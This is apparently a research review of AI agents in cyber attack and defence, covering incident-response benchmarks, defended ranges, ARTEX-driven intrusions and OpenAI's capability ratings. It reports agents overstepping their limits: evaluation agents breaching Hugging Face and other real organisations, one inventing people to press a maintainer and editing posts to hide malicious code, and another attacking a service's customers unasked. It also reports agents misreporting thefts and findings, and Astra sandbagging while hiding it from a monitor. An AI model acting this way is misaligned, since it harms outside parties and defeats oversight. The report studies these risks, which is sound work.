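Jajodia and colleagues wrote 229 questions about 25 incidents from sites that train junior analysts, and added 135 alerts, some real and some false. They reworded questions that gave too much away. For example, one question asked which address carried out a port scan (a search for ways into a machine), which revealed that a scan had happened. They changed it to ask first whether there was any evidence of a scan. Of the 11 models they tested, recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex incidents, but still had a lot of room to improve.

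In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models on Boss of the SOC, a public contest. The agent searches the logs of a fictional company hit by a website defacement and a ransomware attack, then answers 31 questions. For 23 of them, it also receives the answers to earlier questions, so the test is more like continuing an investigation than starting one. They repeated the test without the logs, tools or earlier answers to see how much the models could answer from the question alone.

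| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

A model that gets half the points without seeing any evidence has probably memorised some of the answers, which have been public for years. The results for Terra and Fable 5 are therefore better evidence that models can investigate, although seeing the logs might also help a model recall a published answer.

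The scores also vary between runs. When Kassianik and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 models again later in July, after OpenAI had verified their account, Terra fell to 77.9% and Sol to 78.8%. The researchers don't know why, so differences of a few points between the best models mean little. Verification seems to have affected the attack scores more. Before it, Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at offensive puzzles and none of the investigations. Its score on the puzzles then rose from 9.4% to 87.2%.

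Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more than investigators, but their evidence is mixed. When the limit rose from $0.80 per task to the full budget, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on the offensive puzzles and 2.6 on investigation, while GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 on the puzzles and 6.9 on investigation. Each model gained less where it already scored above 90% on the lower budget and had little room to improve. The results for DeepSeek v4 Flash support the conclusion better. It scored 73.0% on investigation, which left room to improve, but doubling its budget to $4.20 added less than a point.

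### Examining a machine after an attack

In the contest, each question tells the agent what to look for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud machines over a network, choosing attacks that resembled those on 372 real compromised machines. The agent receives a copy of the attacked machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and has to reconstruct the attack and write a repair plan. Earlier benchmarks such as CyberSOCEval and Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench don't include the disk. CyberSOCEval tests how well models understand malware analyses and threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench has agents investigate alerts and logs.

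The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% across detection and repair planning. No model found every problem and planned a complete repair on any of the ten machines. The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but struggled with traces that raised no alert. On average, they detected 75.4% of the items that made up the intrusion, but 58.8% of the mechanisms that would let the intruder back in.

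All the models were worse at planning repairs than at detecting problems. GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 points lower on planning. The models tended to suggest the obvious first fix and leave out the rest, which could easily leave an intruder in the system. Three language models graded the plans, but nobody carried them out, so the scores don't show whether the repairs would have worked or broken something else.

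Researchers have also tested whether agents can look beyond the alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) contains 794 cases, each treated as if nothing happened unless the agent finds evidence that wasn't in the alert. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a harder test by Chona and colleagues, in which agents receive raw Windows logs with no hints and must find when the malicious events took place. The leading models tested "fail badly". They may struggle partly with deciding what to check next, because in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), models did better following a fixed sequence of steps than reasoning freely.

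### The British government's trial

Trials in real organisations could fill some of these gaps, but the British government's main published trial didn't test detection. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how staff from nine government organisations used leading models to search public government code for flaws in weekly sessions over a month.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some of the flaws were already known and covered by other protections. The most serious one described let an outsider run their own code on a key digital service's automated system by posting a comment on a code repository. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

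Models did best when given narrow jobs within a fixed process. One team used six agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work, and then a person checked every line. Agents still produced findings much faster than people could check them. These lessons probably apply to sorting alerts too, but the trial doesn't show whether an agent would notice an intruder.

### Why most ranges have no defenders

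Early ranges such as AISI's had no defenders. Even undefended networks were difficult for models for a long time, so evaluators didn't need defenders to tell stronger models from weaker ones. A defender also makes results harder to interpret, since an attack may fail because the defender is unusually good or lucky. Some commercial ranges don't allow researchers to install a defender.

Results from undefended ranges don't show how often a model would be caught, how much it would slow down to stay hidden, or whether it could recover after losing access. This also applies to Zero Energy, where nobody responded to the alerts. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

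### Adding an automated defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, put an AI defender and an AI attacker on the same network. They report that the defender cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and one of the two defending models, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks.

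On two other networks, from an open-source platform called MHBench, the attacker had an hour to collect flags.

| Network | Defence | Flags the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | Agents covering every machine | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 |
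| 30 machines | Agents covering every machine | 0 of 30 |

The 55% upper limit doesn't cover all of these results, because the attacker still captured between 60% and 70% of the flags when only one machine was defended. The 55% figure seems to come from one of the CYBER RANGES networks, where the attacker took over six machines with a defender present and 11 without one.

More seriously, in the perfect defence of the 30-machine network, the agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The researchers counted only the flags, so the agents lost no points for shutting down the whole network.

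The two CYBER RANGES networks had about 20 and 15 machines. On each, the defender got a map, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On the 20-machine company network, the Opus defender changed all the main user passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found one of the new passwords in the recorded commands and took over the network in about 12 hours instead of four. Part of the drop from 11 machines taken to six may be chance, because an earlier undefended attack had also taken only six after some machines crashed.

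On the other network, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, before it had taken over any machines. The researchers ended the test after seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the same network.

Alias Robotics' own model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines on this network, but it had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the company's firewalls. It was mostly the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, that stopped the attacker. On the 20-machine network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus. But it left the old passwords in place and later locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

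These results come from very few runs, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think they probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. They told the attacker to be stealthy, but it still made thousands of noisy login attempts. In an early experiment, both agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions and stole the administrator passwords in them. A defending agent that controls every machine is therefore a valuable target itself.

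### Letting an agent isolate machines

The main argument for letting an agent cut off machines without approval is speed. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that people can't react fast enough to contain AI attackers. The firm's own experiment doesn't clearly support this. On the 20-machine network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker about 84 minutes before the theft of the company's main password database, and Opus did so about two and a half hours before. A person on duty could have stepped in, though a faster or quieter attacker would leave less time.

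Suppose an agent sees suspicious activity on a machine and thinks there is a probability p that it is a real intrusion. A person will check the machine in t minutes. If the agent isolates the machine and is wrong, the company loses c pounds for every minute the machine is offline. If the agent waits and the intrusion is real, the intruder does d pounds of damage a minute. Isolating the machine at once is cheaper on average if:

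p × d × t > (1 − p) × c × t

The waiting time cancels out, so the agent should isolate the machine if p is greater than c / (c + d). The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the machine:

| Machine | Cost per minute of a false alarm | Cost per minute of waiting during an intrusion | Isolate at once if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | £1 | £500 | 0.2% |
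| File server | £100 | £500 | 17% |
| Payment server | £2,000 | £500 | 80% |

The agent could isolate a laptop on weak evidence, but it would need at least an 80% chance of being right before isolating a payment server. Even with laptops, if a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and only two are real, acting on all of them could needlessly cut off 998 employees.

In practice, costs build up unevenly. If isolating the payment server also causes £20,000 of failed payments straight away, the threshold rises to 84% when a person arrives in 30 minutes and 92% when they arrive in five. Letting the agent act first is less useful when people can respond quickly. But an intruder about to lock the company's files could do most of the damage in the first few minutes, which makes waiting more dangerous. Attackers could also set off false alarms to make the agent shut down an important server.

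A company can limit what an agent does without approval, for example by letting it isolate laptops but requiring it to ask a person before touching the payment server. It can also start with smaller steps that are easy to undo, such as blocking one connection or ending one login session. To set sensible limits, the company needs to know how often the agent raises false alarms on the company's network. It could find out by having the agent recommend actions for a few months without carrying them out, while analysts record which were right.

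The NCSC recommends using AI to detect and contain incidents but says that automating the steps that limit an attack still poses challenges, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. Asokan's *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (2026) reports that the British government announced in July 2026 that it would build Cyber Shield, a system that will use AI agents to detect and mitigate threats at a national level.

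## Intrusions on real systems

Agents could help attackers in three ways. They could make attacks better, so that attackers get into systems they couldn't breach before, or finish before anyone responds. They could make attacks more common, because one person can go after many organisations at once. And they could let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. A spy agency that uses agents to try old methods on 200 ministries instead of ten is an example of only the second, since its attacks are no better and its staff were already skilled.

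Reports of real attacks often mix up the organisations an attacker targeted with those it breached. An attempt takes an agent little effort, so the number of organisations targeted can be many times the number breached.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a group of suspected Chinese state hackers from using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and breached several, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made about four to six important decisions for each one, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

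The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If an agent sends 900 of the 1,000 commands in an intrusion, it has done 90% of the work as counted by commands, even if the operator's few decisions determined whether the attack succeeded.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to catch these mistakes, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

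Several outside researchers doubted the account. They objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to look for the same intruders. Some found it hard to believe that attackers had got so much more out of Claude than legitimate users do. Anthropic had better evidence than its critics, because it could read the group's exchanges with Claude, but outsiders could not check the 80 to 90% figure.

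Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 in a comparison with other misuse of its models, although the group had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. Anthropic says the attack stood out because an agent coordinated it, and expects the scaffold around the model to increasingly set attackers apart.

### What ARTEX adds to a model

The 2025 group built its own scaffold, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download one called ARTEX. It is a penetration-testing framework, software that tests a system's security by trying to break in, which is legal with the owner's consent. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Shivam (2026) reports in *ARTEX explained* that copies and a commercial version are still available.

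The operator connects ARTEX to an external model, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT, and gives it a target and a goal in ordinary language. A planner breaks the goal into tasks for several agents, which run security tools, study the results and decide what to try next. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the framework also gives the agents a shared record of their discoveries and a command shell for running programs.

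All of this helps with long tasks, where agents tend to lose track, though it doesn't teach the model anything about security. If one agent finds a password on a file server, another can use it hours later on a different machine. Dead ends also matter less, because the other agents keep working while one is stuck. In June 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) received testimony about a suspected Chinese group that had combined open-source tools and a memory system in a similar way to attack Asian technology firms.

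Measuring how much ARTEX contributes would require running the same model with and without it. A better scaffold mostly saved money on ExploitBench, and ARTEX probably mostly saves attackers labour.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems researchers examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible refusals when attackers described the work as penetration testing. Most attackers were therefore using models other than those that had done best in the evaluations.

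Three hours is far less than the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on AISI's Zero Energy range. The real targets were probably easier, and an attacker who already has a stolen key can skip much of the work. The FBI's figure also describes some intrusions rather than the typical one.

### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the first known ARTEX attacks in early October. The attacker, who was probably Chinese and after money, broke into a South Korean bank's loan-enquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile system for employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek, also used Claude Code and Grok, and took sensitive data from both systems. iAfrica (2026) lists three banks as targets and says the attacks exposed the personal data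 of about 67,000 people.

Both systems are the kind the FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding, such as partner portals, staff tools and old services that get less attention than a company's main products. An agent can check hundreds of these, which a human attacker might find too tedious.

In a separate South Korean case, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. iAfrica reports that the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX.

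### ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' email and files, so it needs wide access to each customer's Microsoft 365 tenant, which holds that customer's accounts and data. In October 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to sign in to customers' tenants as if they were the backup service. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

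The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress, a security firm, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 of them by 16 October. A day later, Huntress had found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300. The final number is unknown.

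Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which is easy to read as 2,250 breaches. In a later statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the FBI instead refers to "attempted authentication", which agrees with Microsoft's account.

It's also unclear how much the attackers' success owed to AI. For several days in October, Storm-0940 ran an automated campaign to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed attempts, and Microsoft saw no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The stolen credentials did work, but ConnectWise hasn't explained how the group got them. The sign-ins went through the tenants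 in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Huntress concluded that a script was working from a list, and a script can do that without a language model.

Agents may have contributed more after the sign-ins, when the attackers explored some tenants and changed who had administrator rights. At one customer, they added credentials that would have stayed valid until 2028. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), these would have let them return even after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen ones. The same article describes failed attempts on 16 policy and trade organisations, most of which didn't use ConnectWise. A careful human attacker might have checked first, but at this speed a pointless attempt takes almost no time.

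Most of Storm-0940's wider targeting failed too. Microsoft says the group still gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, CNA reports in *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike also found Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021, using ARTEX. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers were active inside nine of these organisations.

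CrowdStrike, however, told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets, or 70%, were either confirmed as breached or showed signs of a breach in which it has moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The attackers' success rate therefore ranges from under 5% to about 70%, depending on how much evidence one requires.

| Operation | Targeted | Breached |
|---|---|---|
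| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | roughly 30 organisations | several |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | none seen |
| Storm-0940's use of ConnectWise credentials | more than 2,250 tenants | more than 300 by 17 October |
| Vapor Panda | more than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 on weaker evidence |

A human operator steered Vapor Panda's agents at important points, with instructions in Chinese. When one approach failed, the agents tried another, but their techniques were familiar. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave them a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. It contained keys that the organisation had probably never replaced, and the agents used them to read its mailboxes.

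The main change was speed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that an attacker typing by hand sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500. An attack may not progress nearly 40 times as fast, however, because an agent may try many things that a skilled person would rule out.

In another campaign, which the security company Kaspersky described in November, people and agents divided the work differently. The attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed software that let a model send commands, gaining control of the network administrators' accounts took three to four days. At one point the agent moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. Defenders would have had two weeks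 to act if they had noticed the first break-in, but very little time if they had noticed only the theft.

### Ten badly secured consoles

The most detailed evidence comes from attackers who failed to protect their own systems. Check Point, a security company, found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes what Check Point learned from them.

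One operator wanted iPhone app-signing certificates, which could be resold. Two installations spent about two weeks attacking ten unofficial app-signing services, while the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest. The agents collected more than 300 certificates with their passwords, then checked them and found that only three still worked.

The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point estimates cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. That is two to four cents per million tokens, compared with about $2.30 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A model at that price can need many more attempts and still cost less overall.

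A second operation targeted 13 sites connected with the trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games. After about five days, the agents had more than 190,000 sets of login data for one game. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that about 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 usable sets in total.

A third operator told the agents to steal cryptocurrency. The agents worked through 292 objectives and produced more than 400,000 messages and 230 security findings. They got into databases and found ways to run their own code on targets, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a payment system had returned "success", though the operator's wallet was empty and had no transactions. Unlike a capture-the-flag task, a real theft has no hidden string to confirm success, so an agent can complete every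 technical step and still be wrong about whether the theft worked.

During this operation, an agent found exposed credentials for the storage that a cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone apps. Nobody had told the agent to attack the service's customers, but it worked out that it could do so through the apps and changed a file in the storage to prove it. The original file was later restored, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

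Google's Rohit Nambiar told iTnews there is no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. Check Point's findings are consistent with this, because a person chose the goals in every operation. But in the cryptocurrency campaign, the operator gave no further instructions after setting the goals. That is less involvement than in the 2025 campaign, where people made four to six decisions per target.

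### Better, more or less skilled

The evidence is strongest for an increase in the number of attacks. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations from one controller, and CrowdStrike concludes in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) that agents probably let one operator attack more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than manual work would allow. CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Some of that rise may be because CrowdStrike got better at recognising ARTEX.

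The number of ARTEX installations is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a publicly visible ARTEX console. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting and may belong to very few people. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that 155 of the 1,465 also ran other tools that Censys classifies as threats. The rest could include legitimate testers, and the count excludes any consoles that criminals have hidden.

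There is less evidence that the attacks are better. The agents mostly exploited weak passwords, missing login checks and old keys, all of which attackers had exploited before. Microsoft lists six groups that have used ARTEX and says it accelerates their existing work. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers likewise says that the main danger is greater speed and scale, and that companies can still detect such attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. CrowdStrike sells that kind of monitoring, but the claim is plausible because ARTEX produces a lot of detectable activity.

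But speed alone can make an old method more effective. A security team that needs four hours to investigate an alert and shut out an intruder will stop an attack that takes two days, but not one that takes three hours. The FBI similarly says that ARTEX's traffic may set off alerts, but that defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

The claim that AI helps less skilled attackers is the hardest to check, because investigators seldom know what an attacker could do without it. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. The operators Check Point described gave few instructions, but a skilled person might do the same to save effort. Vapor Panda was already a capable group, so its case doesn't test the claim.

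In 2025 one person used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000. Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* concludes that a single hacker with limited skills can now launch attacks that once took a criminal team, but it doesn't say how skilled this hacker was. RAND found that people without security training could solve hard puzzles with an agent in 2026, which makes the conclusion more believable. But criminals have to do more than find flaws, and the cryptocurrency operator still couldn't turn 230 findings into money.

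### Test agents that attacked real organisations

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Spider's Web contrasts this with ARTEX, where criminals ordered the break-ins. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

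METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers. They were still working on the test they had been given, but their actions harmed an outside company.

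Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. Its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had configured incorrectly.

AISI found its own case on 28 July. It was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had given the agents internet access to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

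These numbers don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of discovering the problem, but says that in several cases only an alert person prevented a worse outcome.

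AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that they couldn't solve the range without going beyond it. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole cause. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. It doesn't know whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

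AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as evaluators often do, and its monitoring wasn't designed to work in real time. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access on its ranges and to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions immediately.

### Tests of staying in scope

Professional penetration testers agree in advance on a scope, the list of systems they may attack. An agent needs to stay within the same scope, even when the easiest way to finish its job lies outside it. ARTEX lets operators write scope rules, but CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, warns that the software doesn't enforce them. Whether the agents follow the rules depends on the model and how the operator has set it up.

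Evaluators can measure this safely by simulating the outside world as well as the target. According to The Next Web, AISI published results in September 2026 from such a test, in which agents could attack a simulated software supplier that was out of scope. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

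Astra may not be more willing to break the rules, because the figures count only completed attacks and Astra is better at completing attacks of every kind. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, the same figures would mean that Astra completed 73% of its attempts and Sol about 16%. To separate willingness from skill, evaluators also need to count failed attempts. They should repeat the test with an explicit instruction to stay in scope, since a model that ignores a clear prohibition is more worrying than one that was never given any.

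### Attacks that nobody reports

The known cases are a poor sample of all attacks by agents. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reviews March and April 2026. Every operation it documents came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, not through the victims' defences. Careful attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines could avoid both kinds of exposure. Check Point read the databases of only ten of the 1,608 live ARTEX installations it found, all belonging to operators who had left their databases open.

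Failed attacks are also rarely made public, because an organisation has little reason to announce that someone tried to guess its passwords. Suppose agents attack 1,000 companies and get into 100. If 20 of the victims and five of the other companies go public, the success rate among published cases is 80%, when the true rate is 10%. The 80 victims that stay silent may include those whose attackers were hardest to detect, so the published cases could also make the agents seem easier to detect than they are.

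For these reasons, real attacks can't show how often an agent succeeds, and evaluations remain the better way to compare models. The attacks do confirm that agents can plan and use tools to break into poorly secured systems outside the laboratory, even with cheap models. They reveal much less about well-defended networks, because published accounts rarely describe what protections the victims had or whether anyone was monitoring their systems.

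Decoy systems could fill part of the gap, since they record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Amazon's decoys captured what were probably ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The agents searched for credentials to commercial AI models, and their operators used the stolen ones to pay for further searches. Amazon could see what the agents did on its own decoys, but it couldn't verify the successes they reported on other systems.

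## Capability thresholds, restricted access and open-weight models

After measuring a model's cyber skill, a developer has to decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI bases this decision on its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models into capability levels. The levels that matter for cyber are High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model that reaches either level only if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical needs safeguards even for use inside the company.

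### From test scores to a decision

The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives rough pass marks for individual biology tests but none for cyber tests, so people have to judge whether the cyber results as a whole fit the written description of a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards and OpenAI's leaders decide, which means the company is assessing a product it wants to sell.

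Test scores can understate what a model can do. On one biology test Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. A model could also deliberately underperform. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its ability unprompted. But if a future model scores just below a threshold, the score will be weaker evidence than it once was that the model's ability is also below it.

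### What "Critical" means

A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Its own experts tested Astra on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's FrontierCyber test covered far more systems, and Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these zero-days let anyone read and change the data in a widely used database system without logging in.

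Irregular tested Astra on many targets but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI's test used well-defended targets, but only two of them. No published test shows Astra meeting both the "many" and "hardened" parts of the condition. OpenAI judged that the results together were enough, but someone who takes the condition to mean a dozen products with every defence switched on could reasonably say that Astra hadn't met it.

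The phrase "without human intervention" fits better because OpenAI's experts gave Astra no ideas, although they did ask it to adapt its browser exploit to the public release. But the phrase excludes a model that needs a single hint from a specialist, even though such a model could give that specialist almost the same attack. OpenAI covers this case elsewhere by asking whether a model reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker needs.

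AISI's Zero Energy results came three months after the rating and are relevant to the second condition. According to Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the way the models experimented and built their own tools supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. AISI also gave the models no hints beyond their objective, though that objective was narrow. The results don't fully meet the "from start to finish" part of the condition, because the misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems at the outset.

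### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| March | GPT-5.4 | High |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | High |
| August | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

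A developer that rates a model High as a precaution applies the safeguards before it has proof that the model needs them. If that rating is wrong, it mostly inconveniences customers, whereas wrongly rating a model safe could let an attacker do serious damage. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that in March OpenAI extended its coding model's safeguards to a general-purpose model. By September OpenAI had retired both tests it used to decide whether a model should be rated High, because the newest models scored at or near the maximum on them.

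OpenAI first gave the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, which knew who the partners were.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes this as Astra having reached critical hacking abilities, but OpenAI did not claim that until 1 September. In the meantime, OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, which now include encrypting stored copies of the model and monitoring it whenever it uses tools inside the company.

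The ratings are OpenAI's own, so they don't show how its models compare with those of other developers. Companies restrict access differently. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview for the partners in Project Glasswing, whereas CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls OpenAI's programme for defenders more open, though still carefully restricted. If only chosen organisations can use a model, its developer relies mostly on choosing them well to prevent misuse. OpenAI also sells Astra to the public, so it needs the model to refuse harmful requests as well.

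### What the public and vetted defenders get

The public version of Astra will review code for security flaws but won't write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also blocks ordinary users from searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chaining exploits. If an account looks risky, Astra refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

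Defenders can apply for less restricted access through OpenAI's trusted access scheme, which started in February 2026. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests for work such as analysing malware without its source code. Since August the scheme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber.

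Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI tells them not to build Daybreak into products for their own customers.

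OpenAI measured how often its models completed different kinds of security work at each level of access:

| Type of work | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system with permission, to test it) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chains of exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given | 3.5% |

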